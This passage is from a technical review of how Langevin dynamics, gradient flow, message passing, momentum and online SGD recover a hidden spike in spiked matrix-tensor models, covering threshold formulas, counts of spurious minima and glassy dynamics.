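Multiplying by the position at an earlier time gives the correlation:

∂C(t,t′)/∂t = −μ(t) C(t,t′) + Q′(m(t)) m(t′) + ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) Q″(C(t,s)) C(s,t′) ds + ∫₀ᵗ′ R(t′,s) Q′(C(t,s)) ds.

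The last integral is there because the noise that pushes the point at time t is correlated with the noise that had already moved it before t′. The starting values are C(t,t) = 1 and R(t,t′) → 1 as t′ approaches t. The condition C(t,t) = 1 also fixes μ:

μ(t) = T + m(t) Q′(m(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) [C(t,s) Q″(C(t,s)) + Q′(C(t,s))] ds.

For t > t′, the temperature T appears only here. Setting T to zero gives the equations for gradient flow, which at Δ₃ = 1 recovers the signal only if Δ₂ is below about 0.51.

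The equations depend on the whole past because the noise in the data never changes. If the noise were redrawn independently at every moment, its present force would be independent of its earlier ones, and the integrals would vanish. For a matrix alone, Q″ is constant, which makes the system much simpler. With a tensor, Q″ depends on C, so the equations for the three functions have to be solved together.

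### Solving the equations and proving them

Solving the equations numerically takes a lot of computation because they have memory. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues use a fixed time step for short runs. One check used steps of 0.00625 up to time 100, which required 16,000 steps and integrals over the past for each of about 128 million pairs of times. For long runs, they keep a grid of 1,024 times. Whenever the grid is full, they discard every other point and double the step. This lets them start with a step of about 10⁻⁷ and reach times of about a million, but the method becomes unstable when the functions change quickly at late times.

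As in the matrix model, an overlap of exactly zero stays zero in the limiting equations. The solver therefore starts from a positive overlap, usually 10⁻⁴⁰, which is what a random start would have in 10⁸⁰ dimensions.

Mathematicians have proved the equations for several related models. Ben Arous, Dembo and Guionnet, in *Cugliandolo-Kurchan equations for dynamics of Spin-Glasses*, treat noise of several orders at once, without a spike, and show that the correlation and the integrated response converge to the solution of the equations over any fixed time window as N grows. A restoring force keeps their process near the sphere. *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (2023) extends the result to motion exactly on the sphere. Dembo, Guionnet and Mazza, in *Limiting dynamics for spherical models of spin glasses at high temperature*, rigorously derive the solution at high temperature,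 again without a spike.

Liang and colleagues include a spike, but only in a matrix and from a warm start, where no response function is needed. For a spike observed through both a matrix and a tensor, the equations are justified only by the non-rigorous cavity derivation. In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues conjecture that the zero-temperature equations are exact and expect that the proof by Ben Arous, Dembo and Guionnet could be extended to show this.

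### A cleaner tensor slows the dynamics

In the numerical solutions, Langevin dynamics fails in part of the region where AMP succeeds. With k = 3, Δ₂ = 0.7 and an initial overlap of 10⁻⁴, AMP converges within a few dozen steps, and reducing the tensor noise Δ₃ makes its estimate more accurate. When Langevin dynamics succeeds, it eventually reaches the same overlap as AMP. But as Δ₃ falls, the delay before the overlap starts to grow increases so steeply that the process soon appears stuck.

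This happens even though a cleaner tensor contains more information, because a smaller Δ₃ also gives the tensor more weight in the loss. The extra weight amplifies the tensor's noise along with its signal. The noise part of the tensor term has variance N/(3Δ₃), which grows as Δ₃ shrinks. At the equator the tensor's signal is negligible, so the extra weight only makes the landscape rougher.

To locate the threshold, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues measured how long the overlap takes to reach half its final value, then fitted a power law to the growth of this time. At Δ₃ = 1, the fit diverges at Δ₂ ≈ 0.72, with an exponent of 2.24. For Δ₂ between 0.72 and 1, AMP works but Langevin dynamics does not. The researchers cannot prove that the time becomes infinite, but even a very steep rise would make Langevin dynamics impractical. As a check, they used the same fitting method to locate a transition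 already known from AMP, and the result was very close to the known value.

At Δ₃ = 0.9, the estimated threshold for 1/Δ₂ rises toward about 1.49 as the initial overlap falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁴⁰. An overlap of 10⁻⁴ is typical of a random start in 100 million dimensions, so at realistic sizes Langevin dynamics should succeed at a somewhat lower 1/Δ₂ than the limiting threshold.

### A formula for the threshold

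Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also found a simple formula that fits these numbers. It assumes that, while the overlap is tiny, the process behaves as if there were no spike. According to the physics of spin glasses, it then drifts towards threshold states, the positive-temperature counterparts of threshold minima. Each state is a region that the process explores for a long time before leaving, and its walls are almost flat in a few directions. Two points drawn from the same threshold state have an overlap q with each other, given by

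1/(1 − q) = √((k − 1) q^(k−2)/Δₖ + 1/Δ₂).

The process escapes if the spike makes these states unstable. To test this, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues examine the curvature of the free energy, which replaces the loss at positive temperature. At a threshold state, the curvature matrix is a random matrix whose lowest eigenvalue is about zero, plus a downward bend of strength 1/Δ₂ along the spike. The tensor adds nothing to this bend at zero overlap. A BBP transition produces a downhill direction when 1/Δ₂ exceeds 1/(1 − q), or equivalently when

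(1 − q)/Δ₂ > 1.

The AMP recursion leads to the same condition. Suppose AMP's estimate is constrained to have squared length Nq, the same as the average position in a threshold state. Each step then multiplies a small overlap by (1 − q)/Δ₂. Without this constraint, AMP starts with an estimate of almost zero length, so its factor is 1/Δ₂. At Δ₃ = 1 and Δ₂ = 0.8, q is about 0.24, and the factor is 0.95 with the constraint and 1.25 without it. At Δ₂ = 0.6, q is 0.35, and the factor is above one even with the constraint, at about 1.08.

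Combining the two equations gives the threshold

Δₖ = (k − 1) Δ₂² (1 − Δ₂)^(k−3).

For k = 3, the Langevin threshold is Δ₂ = √(Δ₃/2) when Δ₃ is below 2. When Δ₃ is above 2, the Langevin and AMP thresholds are both Δ₂ = 1.

| Tensor noise Δ₃ | Tensor signal λ | Langevin threshold Δ₂ | Matrix signal θ needed by Langevin | Matrix signal θ needed by AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
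| 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 (numerical fit: 0.72) | 1.19 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 0.32 | 1.78 | 1 |

In the last row, the tensor alone contains enough information to recover the spike, yet Langevin dynamics needs the strongest matrix in the table.

The formula is a heuristic. The dynamics approach the threshold states slowly and reach them only at infinite time, so they may escape before getting there or behave differently at late times than the formula assumes. The numerical solutions support the formula at the times they cover. At Δ₃ = 1, the loss first levels off near the value predicted for threshold states, and if Δ₂ is small enough, it later drops as the overlap grows. For k = 4, the numerical boundary folds back on itself at some noise levels, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues leave this case open.

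### The glassiness conjecture

The broader explanation behind the formula is residual glassiness. A glass is a liquid so slow that it never reaches equilibrium, because it keeps getting trapped in metastable states, which are stable for a long time but not forever. In the hard region, exponentially many metastable states with no overlap with the spike surround the equator. The proposal is that many of them survive into AMP's easy region, where they trap Langevin dynamics but not AMP.

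The relation between R and C gives the best evidence that the process is out of equilibrium in the way glass theory predicts. In equilibrium at T = 1, R equals minus the derivative of C with respect to the later time. At k = 3, Δ₂ = 0.8 and Δ₃ = 0.2, where AMP succeeds, this holds in the numerical solution only over short time differences. Over longer ones, the response is about 0.397 times what the equilibrium relation would give, compared with 0.408 from a replica calculation for threshold states. The change happens at a correlation of 0.633, compared with a calculated q of 0.638.

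Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also counted the metastable states directly, using a replica calculation that Antenucci and colleagues had developed for other inference problems. The count confirms that glassy states exist in part of the easy region, but the line where they disappear does not match the numerical threshold, and nobody has explained the discrepancy. The abstract of the first preprint (2019) calls the glassiness explanation a conjecture, whereas the abstract of the published article (2020) presents glassiness as the cause. "Conjecture" is still the better description, because the count gives the wrong boundary and the formula that gives the right one depends on an unproved assumption about where the dynamics goes.

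According to Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, why AMP avoids the trap is also an open question. Based on the growth factors above, the reason may be that AMP's estimate starts short and lengthens only as it becomes informative, so the tensor noise hardly affects it at first. Langevin dynamics stays on the full sphere, where the tensor noise acts at full strength from the beginning.

### Turning the tensor on gradually

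If the tensor does harm near the equator and helps later, the obvious remedy is to add it late. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call this landscape annealing. They run Langevin dynamics at T = 1 with the correct matrix term, but treat the tensor as though its noise variance were

Δₖ + 100 e^(−t/τ),

where τ sets the speed of the schedule. At the start the tensor has almost no weight and the matrix draws the process away from the equator. The tensor then returns to its proper weight and makes the final estimate more accurate.

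For k = 3 this works at noise levels where ordinary Langevin dynamics fails, as long as τ is long enough for the matrix to take effect first. With the effective Δ₃ held at 100, the dynamics takes about 100 time units to find the spike at Δ₂ = 0.7, and probably more than 1,000 at Δ₂ = 0.9. The schedules tested were too fast for Δ₂ = 0.9 and failed there. Slower ones could not be tested because the long-time solver cannot handle changing weights. In principle, a slow enough schedule should succeed everywhere in AMP's easy region, but close to Δ₂ = 1 this is an extrapolation.

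Besides the loss and its gradient, the user must know how to split the loss into a matrix part and a tensor part, and that the matrix part is both informative and easy to optimise. Most learning problems have no such split, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues do not expect the protocol to work for them. The user must also choose τ without knowing how long the escape takes. For the tensor alone, Das and Schramm's trajectory averaging needs no split.

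The remedy is also statistically odd, because the user knows the true noise levels but finds the answer faster by using a wrong value for one of them. For AMP, a theorem that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite rules out any gain from wrong parameters.

Lowering the temperature of the whole loss would not require splitting it, but they say that this cannot avoid the trap. They show no calculation, and their stability condition suggests that whether cooling avoids the trap depends on the tensor noise. At temperature T, the left side of the equation for q becomes T/(1 − q) and the growth factor becomes (1 − q)/(TΔ₂). For Δ₂ = 0.8, the spike starts to attract the process once T falls below 1.25, provided no threshold states have formed. At Δ₃ = 0.2 these states form at T ≈ 1.45, so the process gets trapped first, as they say. At Δ₃ = 1 they form only at T ≈ 1.12, so slow cooling should find the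 spike between T ≈ 1.25 and T ≈ 1.12.

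## Gradient flow among spurious minima

At zero temperature, the Langevin dynamics of the combined model become gradient flow, which cannot escape a local minimum. The model is therefore a direct test of the idea that gradient descent succeeds because there are no bad minima.

In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues counted the minima and tracked gradient flow in the same model. For k = 3 and tensor noise Δ₃ = 1, spurious minima disappear only when 1/Δ₂ exceeds about 2.57, but the flow finds the spike when 1/Δ₂ is above 2. Between these values, it succeeds even though the expected number of spurious minima grows exponentially with N. *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* explains how the flow succeeds, using arguments from physics that are not proofs.

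### The curvature at a stationary point

As before, Q(s) = s²/(2Δ₂) + sᵏ/(kΔₖ) gives both the signal part of the loss, −NQ(m), and the covariance of its noise, NQ(s). Differentiating twice along the sphere gives the Hessian at a stationary point:

H = √Q″(1) · (W + a·I − b eeᵀ).

Here W is a symmetric Gaussian matrix that comes from the second derivatives of the noise, and its eigenvalues lie between −2 and 2. The matrix I is the identity, and e is the unit vector tangent to the sphere that points towards the spike.

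The shift a comes from the constraint to the sphere. If the matrix and the tensor contribute Nε₂ and Nεₖ to the loss, then

a = −(2ε₂ + kεₖ)/√Q″(1),

so deeper points tend to have more positive curvature in every direction. The last term is the downward bend that the signal causes. At zero overlap its strength is

b = Q″(0)/√Q″(1) = (1/Δ₂) / √(1/Δ₂ + (k−1)/Δₖ).

The tensor appears only in the denominator. On the equator it makes the curvature noisier and adds nothing to the bend.

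Apart from the factor √Q″(1), the bulk of the eigenvalues runs from a − 2 to a + 2. If a is below 2, a finite fraction of the directions lead downhill and the point is a saddle. An exception would require deforming the whole eigenvalue distribution. Bonnaire and colleagues show that this has a probability of order e^(−cN²), too small for even an exponentially large number of stationary points to offset, while moving one eigenvalue has a much larger probability, of order e^(−cN). If a is above 2, the bulk is positive and only a single eigenvalue, pulled out by the bend, can still be negative. At a = 2 the bulk touches zero, and physicists call such a minimum marginal.

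### How many minima there are

The Kac-Rice formula turns this description into a count. Let Σ(m, a) be the annealed complexity of the minima with overlap m and shift a. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derive it from the earlier theorem for the tensor alone. After maximising over the possible values of the loss, it reads

Σ = ½ log(Q″(1)/Q′(1)) + ½ log(1 − m²) − Q′(m)²(1 − m²)/(2Q′(1)) − (a√Q″(1) − mQ′(m))²/(2Q′(1) + 2Q″(1)) + D(a) − P(a, b)

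for a of at least 2.

The term ½ log(1 − m²) measures how much of the sphere has overlap m. The next term measures how unlikely it is that the noise gradient exactly cancels the spike's gradient, and the long fraction after it measures how unlikely it is that the loss is low enough to produce the shift a. D(a) comes from the determinant of the Hessian and equals ½ plus the average of log(s + a) over the semicircle distribution of s. P(a, b) measures how unlikely it is that the separate eigenvalue stays positive when it would normally be negative, and is zero if b is at most 1.

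On the equator the most numerous minima are the marginal ones. For b up to 1 the formula simplifies there to

Σ = ½ log r − (r − 1)/(r + 1), with r = Q″(1)/Q′(1).

For a tensor of order 3 alone, r = 2 and Σ = 0.013, the value found earlier. Adding the matrix brings r closer to 1 and makes minima much rarer. With Δ₃ = 1 and 1/Δ₂ = 2, r is 4/3 and Σ is only 0.00098. This gives about e^(984) such minima in a million dimensions and e^(64) in 65,535, but only about e^(1) in 1,000, where "exponentially many" means little. Stationary points of all kinds are far more common, with an exponent of 0.144 per dimension.

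As 1/Δ₂ increases, the landscape passes through three stages. At first, all the minima lie in a band around zero overlap with the spike. Then good minima appear at a large overlap while the band remains. Finally, the band disappears, and every remaining minimum has the same overlap as the best one, to leading order and up to sign when k is even. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call this last change the trivialisation of the landscape.

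For odd k, the band is not centred on zero. Changing the sign of the spike changes the tensor but not the matrix, so at negative overlaps the two signals oppose each other and minima persist to larger 1/Δ₂. In the example with Δ₃ = 1, the formula gives no minima at exactly zero overlap once 1/Δ₂ passes about 2.46, but a few remain at overlaps around −0.07 until 1/Δ₂ reaches 2.57. The published threshold takes the whole band into account.

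### Why the flow approaches threshold minima first

A random start lies on the equator at a loss near zero, far above all the minima. As the flow descends, it passes through regions where the typical stationary point is a saddle with many downhill directions. The number of these directions shrinks until the bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues becomes non-negative. The minima at the loss where this happens are called threshold minima. Their curvature is almost zero in many directions, so they are the widest minima and plausibly have the largest basins of attraction.

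Sarao Mannelli and colleagues borrow this as a working hypothesis from the physics of glasses and compare it with numerical solutions of the CHSCK equations. At Δ₃ = 1 and 1/Δ₂ = 1.9, where the flow fails, the solutions agree with the hypothesis. The shift a rises from zero and settles at 2, and the loss levels off at the value the Kac-Rice formula gives for threshold minima.

The landscape also has much deeper and more stable spurious minima, but on this account they do not trap gradient flow, because in high dimensions a random start almost never lies in one of their basins. In two or three dimensions, a random start would have a reasonable chance of landing in each basin, so the deep minima could trap the flow.

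### How a threshold minimum becomes a saddle

Since the bulk of the eigenvalues already touches zero at a threshold minimum, a small disturbance is enough to make it unstable. The bend towards the spike provides it. For b up to 1 the bend has no visible effect on the spectrum. For b above 1 a BBP transition, the same one as in a plain spiked matrix but at the lower end of the spectrum, separates one eigenvalue from the bulk and places it at

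√Q″(1) · (a − b − 1/b).

Since b + 1/b is greater than 2 when b is above 1, this eigenvalue is negative at a = 2, and the former minimum has exactly one descending direction. That direction leads towards the spike, because the eigenvector has a positive overlap with it (in absolute value). The flow slows down near the threshold minima, drifts along this direction and ends at a good minimum. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues describe this process as "surfing on saddles".

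The threshold for gradient flow is therefore b = 1, or

Q″(0) = √Q″(1).

Writing this out gives 1/Δ₂² = 1/Δ₂ + (k−1)/Δₖ, a quadratic equation with the solution

Δ₂ = [−Δₖ + √(Δₖ² + 4(k−1)Δₖ)] / (2(k−1)).

The flow succeeds when Δ₂ is below this value. For k = 3 and Δ₃ = 1, the value is (−1 + 3)/4 = ½, so 1/Δ₂ must exceed 2.

Deeper minima stay stable for longer. A typical minimum with shift a becomes a saddle only when b + 1/b exceeds a. At 1/Δ₂ = 2.3, b is 1.109 and b + 1/b is 2.011, so only minima with a shift between 2 and 2.011 have become unstable. The highest spurious minima, which the flow reaches first, are therefore also the first to become unstable towards the spike.

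The argument holds whichever minimum the flow approaches. As long as the overlap is negligible, the noise alone determines the path, and the spike is a random direction unrelated to it. The BBP calculation then applies at any point the path reaches. A marginal point is unstable towards the spike when b is above 1, whatever its loss.

### The same condition from the slow dynamics

The dynamical equations lead to the same threshold without any counting of minima. The equation for the overlap has the same form as for Langevin dynamics,

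dm/dt = −μ(t)m(t) + Q′(m(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) Q″(C(t,s)) m(s) ds,

with C the correlation, R the response and μ the term that keeps the point on the sphere.

While m is negligible, C and R behave as in a spin glass without a spike. The system shows aging, which means that it changes more slowly the longer it has run. At late times the position barely moves over any fixed interval, so C stays close to 1. The response has a fast part, which dies out after a finite time, and a slow part, which extends over the whole history but whose total over any fixed interval tends to zero.

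Now add a tiny overlap m = δe^(Λt) and ask whether it grows. For small m, Q′(m) is Q″(0)m. If Λ is very small, the overlap hardly changes while the fast response dies out, so the integral becomes Q″(1)R̄m, where R̄ is the total fast response. The slow part contributes almost nothing, because the factor e^(−Λ(t−s)) cuts off the distant past. What remains is

Λ = Q″(0) − μ + Q″(1)R̄.

The aging solution determines both unknowns, μ and R̄. Marginality requires μ = 2√Q″(1), which puts the lower edge of the Hessian's bulk spectrum at zero. R̄ is the average of the inverse eigenvalues of the Hessian, because a constant force moves the system less along directions of higher curvature. For a marginal semicircle, this average is 1/√Q″(1). These values give Λ = Q″(0) − √Q″(1), so the overlap starts to grow when b passes 1.

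This simple expression for Λ is reliable only where it crosses zero. Further from the threshold, the overlap changes appreciably while the fast response is still active. Keeping the factor e^(−Λτ) inside the response integral leads to

Λ = √Q″(1) · (b − 1)²/b,

which is exactly the negative eigenvalue of the Hessian at a = 2 with its sign reversed. The Hessian and the dynamics therefore agree on the speed of the escape as well as on the threshold. The square means that escape is very slow just above the threshold.

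The heuristic for Langevin dynamics gives the same condition in the zero-temperature limit. For threshold states at temperature T, it required (1 − q)/(TΔ₂) to exceed 1, with q determined by T/(1 − q) = √Q″(q). As T goes to zero, q tends to 1 and the requirement becomes 1/Δ₂ > √Q″(1).

### Maximum-likelihood message passing

The AMP algorithm of the last section estimates the posterior average and does not try to minimise the loss. A fairer comparison for gradient flow is maximum-likelihood AMP, which Sarao Mannelli and colleagues obtain by taking the temperature to zero in ordinary AMP. It rescales its estimate to length √N at every step, and any fixed point it reaches is a stationary point of the loss. Its state evolution, which is rigorous, is

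m′ = Q′(m)/√(Q′(1) + Q′(m)²).

This has the same form as the recursion for power iteration on a tensor, with signal Q′(m) and noise √Q′(1). Near m = 0 each step multiplies the overlap by Q″(0)/√Q′(1), so the algorithm leaves the equator when

Q″(0) > √Q′(1), or 1/Δ₂² > 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δₖ.

For gradient flow, the signal must exceed the noise in the curvature, √Q″(1), while for maximum-likelihood AMP it must exceed only the smaller noise in the gradient, √Q′(1). The two formulas differ only by the factor k − 1 in front of 1/Δₖ. For k = 3 and k = 4, passing this threshold is enough for the algorithm to reach the good minimum. For k ≥ 5, there is a region where the algorithm leaves the equator but stops at a solution with a smaller overlap than the best one.

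### The thresholds side by side

The table gives the smallest 1/Δ₂ at which each method succeeds for k = 3. Numbers in brackets are estimates from numerical solutions of the dynamical equations.

| | Δ₃ = 1 | Δ₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal AMP | 1 | 1 |
| Langevin dynamics at T = 1 (heuristic formula) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Maximum-likelihood AMP | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Gradient flow | 2 (1.97) | 1.37 (1.35) |
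| No spurious minima left | 2.57 | 1.57 |

All five values tend to 1 as the tensor becomes noisier, because a very noisy tensor has almost no weight in the loss, which leaves a plain spiked matrix model.

In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues estimated the threshold numerically by fitting a power law to the growth of the escape time, as they had done for Langevin dynamics. At Δ₃ = 4, the curves for starting overlaps between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴² have the same shape after rescaling, so the estimated threshold does not depend on the starting overlap. The later formula has no adjustable parameters and agrees with both estimates to within about two per cent.

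Gradient flow needs a stronger matrix signal than Langevin dynamics at T = 1, so random kicks help here. With the weighting that maximum likelihood requires, the tensor's noise shapes the landscape near the equator, and the kicks keep the point from settling into the landscape's finest details. Maximum-likelihood AMP also minimises the loss without kicks, yet at Δ₃ = 1 it succeeds for 1/Δ₂ between 1.62 and 2, where gradient flow gets trapped. The failure of gradient flow therefore doesn't prove that the loss is hard to minimise.

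When they succeed, gradient flow and maximum-likelihood AMP reach the same overlap, and the Kac-Rice formula places the best minima there too. For k = 3 this overlap solves

(1/Δ₂ + m/Δ₃)² (1 − m²) = 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

At Δ₃ = 1 and 1/Δ₂ = 2 the solution is m ≈ 0.78, so gradient flow's overlap jumps from zero to 0.78 at its threshold. Minimising the loss then gives a squared error of 0.43 per coordinate, slightly above the 0.38 of the best possible estimator. The difference shrinks quickly as the matrix becomes less noisy.

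### Slow escape from a harmless landscape

Gradient flow can be slow even without spurious minima. At Δ₃ = 4, the landscape is trivial for 1/Δ₂ above 1.57, but Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that convergence slows considerably as 1/Δ₂ falls towards this value. The convergence time rises smoothly through 1.57 and diverges only at about 1.35, well inside the region with spurious minima.

This follows from the formula for Λ. At 1/Δ₂ = 1.57 and Δ₃ = 4, b is 1.09 and Λ is about 0.011, so near the former threshold minima the overlap needs about 90 units of time to grow by a factor of e. Without the tensor, the same matrix would give a rate of 0.064, about six times as high. The tensor no longer creates minima, but it still leaves a nearly flat region that slopes slightly towards the spike. Passing the trivialisation threshold from below brings no sudden gain, because the minima that vanish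 there were not the ones delaying the flow.

### Simulations in 65,535 dimensions

The dynamical equations describe infinitely many dimensions, so Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also ran gradient descent directly, with N = 65,535, k = 3 and Δ₃ = 1. A full tensor of this size has about 47 trillion independent entries, so they kept only N² of them, about 4 billion, along with N√N of the matrix entries. They rescaled the noise so that the loss had the same mean and variance to leading order. The simulations therefore test a diluted version of the model, which should behave like the full model when N is large.

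They averaged the loss over 100 runs at each of four signal strengths. In every case it first approached the value predicted for threshold minima. At 1/Δ₂ = 2.3 and 2.7 it later dropped further as the runs recovered the spike, while at 1.5 it stayed near that value. These three cases match the theory for infinite N.

At 1/Δ₂ = 1.9, slightly below the predicted threshold of 2, some runs succeeded. This is not surprising, because the BBP transition is gradual at finite N. Its width is about N^(−1/3), which is 0.025 here, and b is 0.96 at this value of 1/Δ₂, less than two widths below 1. The simulation supports the mechanism but determines the threshold less precisely than the dynamical equations do.

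### What remains unproved

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call their formula a conjecture from a mathematical point of view, and no proof seems to have appeared since. The state evolution of maximum-likelihood AMP and the formula for the expected number of minima have been proved, but the description of gradient flow relies on dynamical equations that mathematicians have proved for the same noise without a spike, and on assumptions about how their solutions behave at late times.

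The count of minima is an average, so it only bounds the typical number from above. This establishes that the landscape is trivial above 2.57, but not that a typical landscape has spurious minima between 2 and 2.57. On the equator, the simplest form of the replica calculation gives the same complexity for typical landscapes as for the average. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues expect this form to be correct for k = 3, but it may fail in parts of the phase diagram for larger k.

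The evidence is uneven even for k = 3. When b exceeds 1, many of the counted minima are exceptional points, where the separate eigenvalue is positive although it would normally be negative. The term P, which accounts for this exception, comes only from the averaged calculation. Without these points, the formula still gives ordinary minima at zero overlap up to 1/Δ₂ ≈ 2.2. If the replica calculation is right, the flow therefore succeeds among exponentially many spurious minima in at least part of the range, but it is less certain how far towards 2.57 this holds.

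### Do threshold minima really attract the flow?

The most serious doubt concerns the assumption that the flow ends at one predictable loss. This assumption comes from the pure spherical spin glass, whose noise has a single order k. There the shift a is a fixed multiple of the loss, so all marginal minima have the same loss. *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* proves that the dynamics of the pure model reaches this loss as the temperature goes to zero. If the noise at each point has variance N, the loss is −2√((k−1)/k) N, which gives the −1.63N quoted earlier for k = 3. In the combined model's units, the noise of a tensor with Δ₃ = 1 has variance N/3, so the loss is about −0.94N.

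The noise of the combined model is a mixture of orders 2 and k, so the shift depends on 2ε₂ + kεₖ, while the loss is ε₂ + εₖ. Minima with the same curvature can therefore have different losses. Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, studied the consequences in a mixture of orders 3 and 4 without a spike. They solved the dynamical equations for gradient flow from starting points first equilibrated at some temperature.

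When gradient flow started from high-temperature configurations, including random ones, the loss approached the predicted threshold value, −1.690N in the study's units. When it started below an onset temperature of about 0.91, the loss fell below that value and the final position remained correlated with the start. This happened even for starting temperatures above 0.805, the temperature at which the equilibrium dynamics freezes, although the older theory predicted no such correlation there. The flow still tended towards marginal minima from all starting temperatures above about 0.798.

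Folena and colleagues also found that the most numerous minima lie above the threshold energy, contrary to the usual description. This is also true of the spiked model, but the difference is small. At Δ₃ = 1 and 1/Δ₂ = 2, the formulas give a loss of −1.722N at the threshold and −1.714N for the most numerous minima. Marginal minima with zero overlap exist at losses between about −1.724N and −1.705N. When a matrix accompanies the tensor, it is therefore only approximately right to call the threshold minima both marginal and the most numerous.

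A mixture of orders 2 and 3 is closer to the present case, because it is the noise of the spiked model for k = 3. *Gradient descent dynamics in the mixed p-spin spherical model* (Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2020) simulated this mixture in up to 32,768 dimensions, again with a diluted tensor. The largest simulations agreed with the dynamical equations. Runs started at high temperatures all ended at the same loss, while those started just above the freezing temperature ended at a lower loss and kept some memory of their starting point. The theory for the spiked model uses a uniformly random start, so these two studies do not contradict its main assumption.

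Folena and Zamponi (2023), in *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses*, then also questioned the prediction that gradient flow from a random start ends at the threshold energy. They combined noise of order 2 or 3 with noise of a higher order, up to 13, and solved the equations by numerical integration and series expansion. The flow appeared to end above the threshold energy and to keep some memory of its starting point. They could not rule out that this memory fades at times too long to observe. In some mixtures, though, the predicted threshold energy is below the lowest energy in the landscape, so the prediction cannot hold.

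For the spiked model with k = 3, the error in the predicted plateau is probably small. The gap between the final loss and the threshold energy is within numerical precision when the two orders are close, and it grows quickly as the higher order, s, increases. The prediction should therefore be least accurate for a matrix combined with a tensor of high order, a case Sarao Mannelli and colleagues did not compare with simulations.

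The formula for the gradient-flow threshold may hold even when the dynamics have lasting memory. The strength b of the bend does not depend on the loss. The instability requires only that the flow approach marginal points on the equator, and Folena and Zamponi still find that it does. The dynamical derivation also requires the slow part of the response to have a negligible effect. Lasting memory makes this less obvious, and calculations without a spike cannot test it directly.

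### Momentum

Practitioners rarely use plain gradient descent. Many add momentum, so that each step continues part of the previous one. *Analytical Study of Momentum-Based Acceleration Methods in Paradigmatic High-Dimensional Non-Convex Problems* (Sarao Mannelli and Urbani, 2021) derives dynamical equations for two such methods in the combined model. Heavy-ball momentum adds a fixed fraction β of the previous step. Nesterov acceleration evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current point and increases the momentum factor over time, to t/(t + 3) after t steps.

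The derivation uses the cavity method, as for Langevin dynamics, and is not rigorous. Simulations with 1,024 dimensions agreed well with the equations when there was no spike. With a spike, finite-size effects were stronger, so the simulations needed 8,192 dimensions. Sarao Mannelli and Urbani located the recovery threshold for k = 3 by fitting the time each method takes to reach 90 per cent of the best overlap that minimising the loss can give.

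Both momentum methods were faster than plain gradient descent but had the same recovery threshold within numerical accuracy, so momentum did not make recovery possible at noise levels where gradient descent fails.

The Hessian argument suggests why. Momentum changes neither the stationary points nor the signs of their curvatures. With small steps, a point that is stable for gradient descent stays stable with momentum, and a descending direction stays unstable, though the speed along it changes. For a downhill curvature of 0.02 and a step size of 0.01, plain descent enlarges a small displacement by 0.02 per cent per step, heavy-ball momentum with β = 0.9 by about 0.2 per cent, and Nesterov acceleration at late times by about 1.4 per cent. Nesterov acceleration helps most when the downhill curvature is small, as it is just above the threshold.

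Sarao Mannelli and Urbani replaced the exact spherical constraint with a penalty on the length of x, which lets the vector grow somewhat beyond √N. A longer vector gives the tensor more weight relative to the matrix and can shift the threshold for all three methods. Their result therefore compares the algorithms on the same loss, and the common threshold may differ from the formula's value for the sphere.

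## Online stochastic gradient descent, one sample per step

Gradient flow on a fixed loss is hard to analyse because the same noise affects its whole path. Online stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a new sample for each step and then discards it, so the noise never repeats. This makes the analysis much easier, and theorists can prove both when the algorithm succeeds from a random start and when it fails.

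Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, study the simplest version. The estimate x is a unit vector, so its overlap with the spike is m = ⟨x, v⟩. At step t the algorithm receives a sample Yₜ, moves from x to

x − (δ/N) ∇L(x; Yₜ),

and rescales the result to length one. The number δ sets the step size.

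### What fresh samples change

The current point depends only on samples the algorithm has already used, so it is independent of the next sample. The noise in the next gradient therefore has mean zero given the past. The noise components along the spike add up to a martingale, a sum in which each new term has mean zero given the earlier ones. After T steps this sum has a size of about δ√T/N, whereas it would be δT/N if the noise always pointed the same way.

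The recovery theorem for online SGD covers every starting point with a positive overlap of order N^(−1/2), because the starting point is fixed before the samples arrive and so cannot depend on their noise.

A single sample gives a very noisy gradient. The noise has length about √N, while the part of the gradient that points towards the spike shrinks as the overlap shrinks. The algorithm has to average out this noise over many steps, and each step uses a new sample.

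### The information exponent

Averaging the loss over the data gives the population loss. In these models it depends on x only through the overlap m, so we can write it as φ(m). The information exponent is the order of the first non-zero derivative of φ at m = 0, and that derivative must be negative for the loss to fall towards the spike. For a spiked tensor of order k, the population loss is proportional to −mᵏ, so the exponent is k. A spiked matrix has exponent 2, and so does a matrix combined with a tensor, because the lowest-order term dominates near m = 0.

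The definition also applies to problems without a tensor. In a single-index model, each sample consists of a Gaussian vector a and a label y = f(⟨a, v⟩) plus noise, where f is a known link function and v is the hidden direction. Ben Arous and colleagues show that for the squared loss

φ(m) = 2 Σⱼ uⱼ² (1 − mʲ) + constant,

where uⱼ is the coefficient of f on the j-th Hermite polynomial. These polynomials (x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on) are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution. The exponent is the first j ≥ 1 with a non-zero coefficient.

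Small changes to f can change the exponent a lot. Both x and x³ have exponent 1, but their combination x³ − 3x has exponent 3. In a mixture of two Gaussian clusters centred at v and −v, the exponent is 1 if the clusters have unequal weights and 2 if the weights are equal.

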